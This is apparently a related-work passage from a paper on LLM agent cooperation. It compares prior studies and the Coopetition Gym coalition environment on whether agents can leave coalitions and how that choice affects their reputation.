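None of these experiments lets agents leave a coalition freely while varying how much leaving damages their reputation. Chen's agents could leave, but the damage to their reputation did not vary. Ren and colleagues switched reputation on and off, but agents revised reputation scores after meetings and gossip, so dropping a contact was not itself penalized. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, agents can change coalitions, but a coalition's value depends on its members' capabilities, not on whether they have deserted others. Players in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) could end a match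 and move on to a new opponent, but the study did not examine partner choice in depth.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), groups of four play a public goods game for six rounds in each of three versions: without gossip, with gossip about members sent to their future partners, and with both gossip and a vote in which two votes exclude a member for the round. Comparing the last two versions shows what the threat of exclusion adds to gossip, but members face that threat for contributing too little rather than for leaving.

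The reinforcement-learning environment closest to the question, Coopetition Gym's *CoalitionFormation-v0*, has a similar limit, because its agents choose only how much effort to make and so cannot leave for a better offer. Six agents make this choice over 150 steps. The coalition expels a member whose loyalty score falls below 0.15, which halves what that member earns. The member can return after five steps if its score has recovered to 0.4. The coalition never expels anyone once it is down to three members, so any free-riders among those three can stay.
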